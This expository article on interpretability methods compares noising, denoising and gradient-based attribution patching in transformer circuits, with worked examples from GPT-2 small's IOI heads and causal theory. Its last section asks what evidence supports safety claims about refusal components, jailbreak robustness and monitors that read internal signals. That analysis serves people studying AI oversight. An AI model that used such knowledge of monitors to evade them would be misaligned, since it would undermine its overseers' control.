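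Chen and colleagues use noising and denoising together to sort the edges of a circuit. If only noising finds an edge, they assign it to an AND gate. If only denoising finds it, they assign it to an OR gate, and if both do, to a sum. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) adopts the same rule. The rule needs comparable cut-offs for the two searches, because an edge from a sum that narrowly misses one cut-off will look like part of a gate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes with different functions.

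### The interaction effect

Real activations take values other than 0 and 1, so a general measure has to allow for partial dependence. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) obtains such a measure from four runs. Y(component, rest) denotes the metric, where each argument is 1 for a clean state and 0 for a counterfactual one. "The rest" means everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component, such as the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. Later components respond as usual in all four runs.

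noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

interaction effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

The interaction effect is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the sum. (The noising effect is the fall in the metric, so a positive number means that the component helps in both tests.)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe denoising as measuring the "pure" effect through the component, and noising as measuring that effect plus the interaction. The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the causal paths that produce it. But this relation gives no reason to prefer either test, since the denoising effect also equals the noising effect minus the interaction. Like noising, denoising measures the component's effect in one particular state of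 the network.

The interaction can also be written in terms of curvature. Let m be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and b the change in the rest. For a smooth metric,

interaction effect = mᵀH̄b,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs. A component's own curvature has m on both sides of the matrix. Here b is on one side, so the product measures how much a change in the rest of the network alters the component's slope.

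The interaction is zero if the component or the rest is the same on both inputs, or if their effects add. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of the length of m, the length of b and the largest curvature in the parallelogram. Similar prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that, for six heads in GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved the head's activation towards its counterfactual value.

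### Two gradients for one component

Attribution patching can use the gradient from the clean run, which estimates the noising effect, or from the counterfactual run, which estimates the denoising effect. The two estimates can differ even when both are exact.

Suppose the metric is a₁a₂, with clean values of (4, 3) and counterfactual values of (1, 2). Noising a₁ lowers the metric from 12 to 3, a fall of 9. Denoising it raises the metric from 2 to 8, a rise of 6. The slope with respect to a₁ is 3 in the clean run and 2 in the counterfactual run, and a₁ changes by 3, so the gradient estimates are 9 and 6, which match the sizes of the two effects exactly. The difference of 3 between the effects is due to the interaction between a₁ and a₂, so a better approximation would not remove it.

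Curvature in the component's own direction generally also separates the two gradients. Suppose the metric is z², where z is the component's output plus the contribution of the rest. The output and the contribution are both 0 on the counterfactual input, and they are 1 and 2 on the clean input. The noising effect is 9 − 4 = 5 and the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1, so the interaction is 4. The gradient estimates are 6 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input. They differ by 6 rather than 4 because of the component's own curvature, so the difference between gradient estimates doesn't reliably measure interaction. Measuring it exactly takes two patched runs per component, plus two unpatched runs that all the components share.

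Chen and colleagues conclude that attribution patching finds no edges of an OR gate when it estimates noising, and none of an AND gate when it estimates denoising. This follows from the gates' slopes with respect to A. The OR gate, A + B − AB, has a slope of 1 − B, which is 0 in the clean run, where B = 1. The AND gate, AB, has a slope of B, which is 0 in the counterfactual run. These zeros are correct, because the exact patches also have no effect.

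Some methods that use exact patches find one edge of each such gate. They test edges in sequence and leave the unimportant ones patched. After they discard A from an OR gate, patching B changes the output, so they keep B. This works because the network's state changes between tests, and recomputing the gradients after each removal could provide the same advantage.

### How often the two tests agree

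Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by noising and by denoising, using exact patches for both. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings.

| Model | Task and counterfactual | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
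| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small | Completing a range of years, start year changed to end in 01 | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, all names replaced | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | IOI, all names replaced | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Completing a range of years, start year changed to end in 01 | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the clearest evidence that the choice of counterfactual matters, because the model and task are the same in both. At a correlation of 0.10, a head's rank in one test barely predicts its rank in the other. A gradient that matched the noising effects perfectly would look nearly useless when compared with the denoising effects.

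Common benchmarks may hide this problem. Researchers often test circuit-discovery methods on transformers whose correct circuits are known in advance, because a program called Tracr compiled them from hand-written code. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between components in 99 of 129 such networks. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the combined effect of several components is usually the sum of their separate effects.

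### The IOI heads under both tests

The disagreement depends on the heads' roles. The next table shows average effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 small, over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts with all the names replaced.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
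| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Of the 144 heads, L9H9 ranks first in importance by denoising but twelfth by noising. L9H6 ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, where it appears to harm the model. Both heads write the correct name to the output, so their clean activations promote that name even in the counterfactual run. When these heads are removed from the clean run, other heads compensate for much of the loss.

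Induction, duplicate token and previous token heads show the opposite pattern. They help signal that a name has appeared twice. No name is repeated in the counterfactual prompt, and restoring one part of the signal there has almost no effect. Noising ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 that high, at 19th. The cutoff is 26 because the known circuit has 26 heads.

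Noising and denoising can agree closely and still miss components of the circuit. When the counterfactual only swaps the names, their rankings of the heads nearly match, but noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. The rankings also use average effects, and the effects vary widely across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average.

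### Interactions within groups

Circuit studies usually patch many components at once, and the components' individual scores may not predict the combined effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two components as the loss from noising both minus the sum of the losses from noising each alone. It is positive for an OR gate, where only noising both does damage, and negative for an AND gate, where noising the second component adds no further damage. The interaction effect has the opposite sign in each case.

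The loss from noising a larger group equals the sum of the individual losses plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. For example, if the output is min(1, a + b + c) and all three values are 1, setting any one or two of them to zero leaves the output at 1, so every individual loss and every pairwise term is zero. Setting all three to zero lowers the output to 0, and the three-way term accounts for the whole loss. A group of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions, or about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

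Noising that circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the circuit alone also lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised. Whether those 118 heads raise or lower the logit difference therefore depends on the state of the circuit. Part of the extra damage from noising the circuit alone may come from mixing activations from two prompts, which can put the network in an unnatural state.

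Cross-interactions between pairs of heads give more detail than the interaction effect of a single head. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate token or previous token head have a negative cross-interaction, as expected if they work in series. S-inhibition heads have a positive cross-interaction with the negative name movers, because noising an S-inhibition head reduces the harm that a negative name mover does. Noising L8H6, for example, halves the harm from L10H7, from −1.25 to −0.62. L10H7 and L5H5 both have positive interaction effects in the table above, although L10H7 harms the model's performance and L5H5 helps it. The sign of a single component's interaction effect can't distinguish these relationships, and not all of them fit an AND or OR gate.

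On the task of completing a range of years, replacing the output of one early MLP layer in GPT-2 small with its average lowered the metric by 0.374. Doing the same to the next layer lowered it by 0.517, and doing both lowered it by 1.107. The two separate losses add up to about four-fifths of the joint loss. The remaining 0.216 appears only when both layers are replaced, so each layer partly compensates when only the other is replaced.

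### Backup heads that don't step in

A negative interaction effect may suggest that a head is a backup, because the head matters less when the rest of the network is in its clean state. Four of the eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit behave much like name movers, and all four have negative interaction effects. If they were backups for the name movers, noising the name movers should make these four heads more important.

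The noising effects of three of the four heads (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) change by at most 0.02 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues also noise the three name movers. The effect of the fourth, L10H6, rises by 0.10. The effects of two heads that behave less like name movers rise more. L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from harming the model (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

This is consistent with the evidence that the eight heads compensate as a group. Their individual gains add up to about 1.06, close to the rise of 1.11 that Gong and colleagues found in the group's direct contribution. The measures differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But about four-fifths of the gain comes from L11H2 and L10H2. The interaction effect describes how a head depends on everything else at once, so it can't be used to identify which head, if any, that head backs up.

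### Patches that suffice and ablations that don't matter

Two interventions can also give opposite results when the components don't interact. Khemais proves this for the idealised linear network with additive components. In some cases, patching any single component flips the network's decision, but deleting any one of them does not.

The proof uses an example with two or more components. Each has a level of 1 on input A and −½ on input B, and adds that level to the decision score. The sign of the score determines the network's decision, and the score on B is −1. Patching any one component from A into B raises the score by 1½ to ½, which flips the decision. Deleting any one component raises the score by only ½ to −½, which leaves the decision unchanged.

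Khemais attributes the result to redundancy and reports a similar pattern in a small trained transformer. But each component in the construction changes the score by the same amount regardless of the others, so the components don't interact in their effect on the score. The patch and the deletion lead to different decisions because the patch moves the component three times as far, and only the patch pushes the score across the threshold. Multiplying the gradient by the component's displacement in each case predicts the change in score exactly. A finding that a component is "sufficient but not necessary" is therefore weak evidence of redundancy when it comes from comparing decisions under different replacements.

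### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed effects that would have happened without one of their causes. They usually start from the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis put into its modern form in 1973. In its simplest version, C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted this theory and its problems.

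One problem is overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if one of them hadn't thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under the simple test. The OR gate under noising has the same structure. Another problem is preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. The bottle would again have broken without Suzy's throw, although her throw clearly broke it and Billy's didn't.

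Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption and says that ablation would reveal the main component but not its backup. But if the backup were perfect, ablation would reveal neither, since the output would stay the same. Researchers can find the name movers by ablation because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the backups are imperfect.

Mueller argues that these puzzles also arise for a network's continuous activations, and not just for events that either happen or don't, because neurons can saturate. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, removing just one of them has little effect. Researchers also turn continuous effects into yes-or-no answers when they choose a cut-off for including a component in a circuit. Mueller concedes, however, that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several causes in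 a network produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up.

### Holding other variables fixed

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the counterfactual test but allow other variables to be held at chosen values during it. Roughly, X is an actual cause of an outcome under these conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. For some choice of other variables and values to hold them at, removing X prevents the outcome. With X in place, the outcome must still happen under any part of that choice, even if some of the remaining variables return to their actual values.
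3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. If we keep the second match unlit, the fire depends on the first, so the first match is a cause. The second match is a cause for the same reason.

In the rock example, if we hold Billy's throw at "didn't happen", whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw. The same argument for Billy's throw fails the last part of condition 2. Suppose Billy throws and Suzy doesn't. If we set the variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle back to its actual value, "no", the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

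*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the test by allowing variables to be held only at their actual values. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because if she doesn't throw and Billy's rock is held at "doesn't hit", the bottle survives. The two matches together are now the cause, and each match is only part of it. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies this version to neural networks, partly because it handles preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also builds on it and tests its method on preemption and overdetermination.

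Several interventions on networks differ in what they hold fixed. Noising holds nothing else fixed. Denoising holds what the rest of the network passes to later layers at its counterfactual value. Measuring a direct effect holds later components at their actual values. On this view, L9H9's scores of 2.575 and 0.294 measure two different effects of the same head, and neither is its true importance.

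The definitions determine whether something is a cause, not how large its effect is, and the answer can depend on a threshold. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only A is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. The pollution adds up in the same way in all three cases, and only the threshold differs. Similarly, whether a component counts as part of a circuit can depend on the cut-off used.

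### The size of the search

The main practical objection is that nobody knows in advance which components to hold fixed or patch together. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the simplified definition. A proposed choice of variables is therefore easy to check, but every known method for finding one can take exponential time in the worst case.

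Mueller recommends testing components in both directions, which finds the parts of a simple AND or OR gate without a search over groups. This can fail when gates are combined. Suppose the output is (A AND B) OR (D AND E), with all four components at 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual. Noising A doesn't change the output, because D and E are still 1. Denoising A doesn't change it either, because B is still 0. The interaction effect is also zero, and so are the gradients in both runs if the gates are products. The same holds for B, D and E. Chen and colleagues' analysis excludes such cases by assuming that each gate feeds the output directly.

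Greedy search is a common compromise. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied how often two symbols appeared in a prompt and measured the shift in Pythia-410M's preference between two answers. They looked for a small set of attention heads responsible for the shift. Zeroing the set's outputs had to remove the shift, and patching in average outputs from the opposite condition had to reproduce it in both directions.

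Each set was built one head at a time from a pool of 48, with the whole set scored at every step. Choosing up to 12 heads this way takes at most 510 evaluations, compared with about 70 billion for every possible set of 12. In three of four arrangements of the symbols, these sets reproduced the shift better than sets of the same size whose heads were chosen by their individual scores, by 0.083 to 0.111 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They were slightly worse at removing the shift, by 0.018 to 0.049.

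A greedy search can still miss the four components in the combined gate, because adding any one of them first brings no improvement. The researchers who found the IOI backups avoided this problem by removing all three name movers together, since they already knew the heads did the same job. Sorting the circuit's 26 heads into seven such groups leaves only 127 combinations to test. But this requires knowing what the heads do, which is often what the search is meant to discover.

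## What a disagreement shows about the network

If a gradient estimate and an exact patch effect for the same component disagree, and both use the same variable, metric, starting input and replacement, the metric must change nonlinearly somewhere between the original activation and its replacement. A few more runs can narrow down where and why. Moving the activation one hundredth of the way to its replacement can help rule out a coding error. The metric should change by about one hundredth of the gradient estimate. If it doesn't, the problem is more likely to be in the code or the numerical precision than in the network.

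### Four patterns

| Pattern | Candidate causes | Test that separates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small gradient estimate, large patch effect | Saturation, a threshold not yet reached, direct and indirect effects that cancel, or a flat metric | Freeze later layers one at a time and recompute the gradient. It grows if the frozen layer was cancelling something, but stays small if the layer was saturated. Switch to a logit difference to rule out a flat metric. |
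| Large gradient estimate, small patch effect | A curve that levels off, or a backup that takes over partway | Ablate the suspected backup and repeat the patch. The effect grows if the backup was hiding it. |
| Opposite signs | A metric that turns round along the path, direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel, or an unnatural state | Look for the turning point, measure the direct effect, then check later neurons for unusual activity. |
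| Both small, but a large joint effect | Components that can replace one another, or a score with a threshold, such as accuracy | Patch the group together and score it in logits. Independent contributions then roughly add up, but redundant ones do not. |

In the last pattern the two scores agree, so comparing them would never reveal the problem.

### Sweeping the patch path

The most useful single test is to sweep along the patch path, setting the activation to a + td for t = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and rerunning the rest of the network each time. The resulting plot shows the metric against t alongside the gradient's prediction, which is a straight line with slope ∇M(a) · d. The tenth point is the exact patch, so the sweep takes nine more forward passes than the patch alone.

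The table shows the results a sweep would give on some simple curves. It lists the change in the metric from its starting value at every second point.

| Curve and patch | t = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Gradient estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3a + 1, from 2 to 5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 9 | 9 |
| Sigmoid, from 6 to −2 | −0.010 | −0.055 | −0.229 | −0.596 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
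| Sigmoid, from 0 to 6 | 0.269 | 0.417 | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.498 | 1.5 |
| max(a, 0.9), from 1 to 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| a², from −1 to 2 | −0.84 | −0.96 | −0.36 | 0.96 | 3 | −6 |

A straight line means the gradient and the patch agree along the whole path, which is stronger evidence than agreement at the end. A flat start followed by a steep change, as in the second row, suggests saturation or a threshold. A steep start that levels off means the gradient overstates the effect. The third and fourth rows both have this shape, but one comes from a saturating function and the other from a second component taking over. Ablating the second component in max(a, 0.9) would make the curve a straight line, while the sigmoid's curve would not change.

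A curve that changes direction, as in the last row, suggests that opposing effects dominate on different parts of the path, or that the path passes through unnatural states. The points between the two ends are blends that the network may never produce on real inputs, so a bump in the middle can result from the choice of path and be irrelevant to the patch, which depends only on the two ends.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran sweeps of this kind with 50 points in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They replaced the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, with blends of its values on two prompts, and measured how far the final layer's output moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve of output change against blend was close to straight for similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". For dissimilar prompts,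 it was flat, then jumped, then flattened again. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and the curve was nearly straight in models with random weights. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

The jump in the output is not necessarily caused by a single neuron crossing its threshold. Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign between the two ends, but the output appeared to jump only once. These patches also replaced the whole residual stream at one position. Patching a single head causes a smaller displacement, so it may well give a gentler curve.

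Even a clear flat stretch has several possible explanations, and a sweep would look the same under each. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) lists three: the network may be correcting small errors, it may have learned to be robust in some more general way, or it may be mapping unnatural states back to natural ones.

It is best to plot each prompt separately before averaging, because averaging can hide sudden jumps. If the metric jumps at t = 0.1 on one prompt, at 0.2 on the next, and so on, the average over ten prompts is a straight ramp. Janiak and colleagues avoided this by finding the steepest slope of each curve and then taking the median.

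### Further checks and their cost

A sweep usually leaves more than one candidate. The first checks below don't require a guess about the cause. The compute figures are for one component on one prompt pair and exclude the two runs needed to save the activations on both inputs.

| Check | Forward passes | Backward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweep the path at ten points | 10 | 0 |
| Reverse the patch | 1 | 1 |
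| Hold later components fixed | 2 | 1 |
| Patch jointly with a suspected partner | 2 per partner | 0 |
| Change the replacement value | 1 per value | 0 |
| Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges | 1, plus 1 per reference prompt | 0 |

With one partner and one alternative replacement, the whole list takes 17 forward and two backward passes, equivalent to about 21 forward passes, plus the reference prompts. Running it on every component would take too much compute, but errors are often concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error in the gradient estimates.

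There are two ways to reverse a patch. The first uses the backward pass to take the gradient at the far end of the same path. The exact effect of going back is the same size as before, so any difference in the size of the estimate must come from curvature. The sigmoid patch between 6 and −2 showed a large difference of this kind. The second uses the forward pass for denoising. If the exact effect changes size under denoising, the component interacts with the rest of the network.

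**Holding later components fixed** shows where the curvature arises. In Wang and colleagues' path patching method, one run freezes all the other attention heads at their original values and records what the chosen target receives from the patched head. Another run feeds the recorded values to the target and lets everything after it respond. The backward pass gives the gradient along the same route. If the gradient estimate and the patching effect now agree, the frozen heads caused the original disagreement. The method recomputes the MLP layers, so curvature in those layers needs a separate test.

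Joint patching requires one run with only the partner patched and one with both patched. A joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects indicates an interaction but doesn't identify its type.

**Changing the replacement** doesn't require a new gradient, because the gradient depends only on the starting point. Multiplying the same gradient by the new displacement gives the new estimate. *CircuitKIT* (2026) shows how much the replacement can matter. It used edge attribution patching on the IOI task to choose a circuit of 825,754 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit scored 0.893 out of 1 on a patching test, but −0.350 when zeros replaced everything outside it, which means the behaviour had reversed. This is one run on one model, and it concerns a whole circuit, but a component's effect could change sign for the same reason.

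The clamping test comes last because it needs a set of reference prompts to establish each neuron's normal range. The experiments with planted pathways showed that passing the test doesn't rule out an unnatural combination of individually normal values.

### Head L4H11

Zhang and Wang's figures for L4H11, an attention head in GPT-2 small, are enough to work through part of this procedure. Over 50 IOI prompts with the names swapped, the head had an exact effect of 0.765, ranking 7th of 144 heads. Its gradient estimate was 0.174, ranking 27th. One curvature correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, far above the 0.3 threshold for a suspect estimate.

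This case fits the pattern of a small gradient and a larger effect. The original estimate was too low by 0.591, and the correction made up 0.230 of that, or 39%. The rest must come from curvature that changes along the path. The reliability score correctly flagged the head but understated the error, implying about 1.3 times the estimate when the actual error was 3.4 times.

These numbers also suggest what a sweep would look like. The simplest curve that fits all three is

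0.174t + 0.230t² + 0.361t³,

which reaches only 0.19 at the halfway point, a quarter of the full effect. The metric should therefore change slowly at first and faster later. Zhang and Wang don't report a sweep for this head, so the change could be gradual or could come in a sudden jump.

The disagreement had limited practical effect. Of the 26 heads with the largest exact effects, L4H11 was the only one missing from the top 26 by gradient estimate. It was also the only head in the top ten by exact effect that was missing from the corrected top ten. Exact patching of the 30 heads with the highest gradient estimates would have found it, with 30 forward passes per prompt instead of 144.

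It is less clear why the gradient missed L4H11. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head and attribute the error to a nonlinear interaction between its detection of repeated names and the name swap. But Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous token head. On random text, it and L2H2 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads. The diagonal attention pattern that Zhang and Wang present as a sign of duplicate detection also fits this role. Their figure swaps the roles of two other heads, labelling L10H7 a name mover and L9H9 a negative name mover, so the label for L4H11 is probably a mistake too.

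Wang and colleagues found that L4H11 affects the output through the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". Keys act only through a softmax, and the gradient estimate may differ from the patching effect because that softmax is saturated at the start of the patch. One can test this by freezing the induction heads' attention weights at their clean values, patching L4H11 again and recomputing its gradient. If the estimate and the effect then agree, the softmax was responsible. Noising with swapped names missed the induction heads in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, so L4H11 may also affect the output by another route.

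The direction of the patch also matters. Zhang and Wang's introduction describes denoising, while their notation and appendix describe noising. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all the names, they found a clear effect for this head with noising and almost none with denoising. The published figures also average over prompts, and their rankings use the absolute size of each effect, so they can't show whether L4H11 helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

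### Rankings across prompts and settings

Averages can hide opposite effects. If a component raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, and accurate gradient estimates also average to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports a circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt but singular verbs when patched into another.

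Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores vary from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean for exact patch effects, but often exceeded the mean for gradient estimates. They conclude that the approximation adds noise, but the estimates generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. The ratio was higher because their means were smaller by an even larger factor.

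An average over many prompts can still be fairly precise despite variation of this size. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Strong edges should stay near the top of the ranking, while edges close to the cut-off move in and out of the circuit as the sample of prompts changes. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that recur from prompt to prompt.

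Méloux and colleagues then compared whole circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from resampled versions of the same data had an average index of 0.561, compared with 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the paraphrase test left out subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Researchers who save the scores for each prompt can recompute the average scores and reselect the circuit without running the network again.

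Changing the settings had an even larger effect. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct completed a range of years, changing both the replacement value and the way of combining scores across prompts reduced the index to 0.086. The two circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so this index means they shared only three. Yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%. On the other two tasks, the circuits disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how the model works.

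Some of this variation comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's average gradient by its total change, even if the activation changes during only part of the path. Suppose the gradient is 3 over the first half of the path, while the activation stays at 0, and 1 over the second half, while the activation rises to 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 2, although the activation contributed only 1. Wu and colleagues multiply each gradient by the change in the activation at that step, which gives 1. When they resampled the prompts, the circuits their method found overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's or more, across four models and three tasks.

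Better scoring doesn't remove differences that come from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This is compatible with the high paraphrase score from Méloux and colleagues, because they averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit and didn't paraphrase prompts for this task. A ranking averaged over both groups of templates may not describe either group.

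Irrelevant details can also change the result. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that changing only the names in IOI prompts altered the circuits from edge attribution patching. ACDC, an exact-patching method, was sensitive to the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. But circuits with different edges can still behave the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on 136 pairs of prompt variants, and the circuits failed to transfer in both directions in only seven pairs.

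### When the tests agree

When a gradient and a patch agree, the gradient has predicted the effect of that patch. But if the patch creates an unnatural state, or the counterfactual changes the wrong thing, both numbers have the same error.

Adding more kinds of test doesn't necessarily help. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that seemed to handle arithmetic with clock times. Ablating five of them lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Quirke could also read information about the task from the heads' activations, and restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

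If that head carried the instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The patch raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But a control patch from a prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something broader than the choice of operation.

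## Which measure of importance a safety claim needs

Quirke's attention head passed three tests even though it didn't carry the instruction to add, because none of the tests checked whether the instruction could move to another prompt. Safety claims can also go beyond their evidence. Suppose a chatbot refuses harmful requests, and one component is active whenever it does. A developer might claim that this component drives the refusals, that no other component does, that removing it would end them, that refusals are stable under small changes, or that a monitor reading the component will keep detecting harmful requests. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and they need different evidence.

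| Claim | Gradient | Single patch or ablation | Group patch or ablation | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This part drives the behaviour | Suggests it | Supports it on the inputs tested | Needed if the part acts only with others | Rarely needed |
| No other part does | No | No | Supports it for the groups and inputs tested | Can establish it over a stated range |
| Removing it removes the behaviour | Predicts it at best | Supports it on the inputs tested | Needed if "it" is several components | Can establish it over a stated range |
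| The model is stable under small changes | Only very close to the inputs tested | Only for the changes tried | Only for the combinations tried | Can establish it over a stated range |
| A monitor reading this part will keep working | No | Shows whether the behaviour can go on without the signal | The same, allowing for backups | Only for a stated range of inputs |

### Driving a behaviour

A single patch can show that a component drives a behaviour, because the claim requires only that one change to the component changes the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place such claims on Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association (whether A goes along with B), intervention (whether changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (whether changing A would have changed B on one particular input).

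Refusal is their running example. If a layer's activations predict refusals, a researcher can use that layer to detect refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the model has no other refusal mechanism, or that this one will hold against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards).

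Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That estimate depends on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They call their work a pilot study and attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, so the study is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong findings.

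A gradient belongs on the middle rung because it is the effect of a tiny intervention divided by the intervention's size. If the gradient isn't zero, some small change to the component must change the metric. But the gradient doesn't give the effect of fully replacing the component, or of making the same small change on another input. Joshi and colleagues list inferring a global causal role from local sensitivity among the field's common errors, because sensitivity on one input may not hold on others.

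### Claims of absence

It is much harder to show that nothing else drives the refusals. When two components can replace each other, as in min(1, a + b), gradients and single ablations can both miss them.

A claim of absence needs both single-component and group tests, because single-component tests miss components that can replace one another, and group tests miss components that cancel. For example, let y = a + b − c, with all three values at 1. Setting b alone to zero lowers y to 0, and setting c alone to zero raises it to 2, but setting both to zero leaves y at 1.

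Researchers can test every combination of components in a small group. Quirke did this with sets of five attention heads, each of which has 31 non-empty subsets. On arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one head accounted for most of the effect. On questions about the properties of digits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the effect was spread across all five. Such tests show how the selected heads combine, but not whether a head outside the set also matters.

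The claim also has to cover untested inputs. Suppose that after an ablation, a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. The true rate of harmful answers could still be 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million trials, and the result would apply only to the kinds of prompt in the sample.

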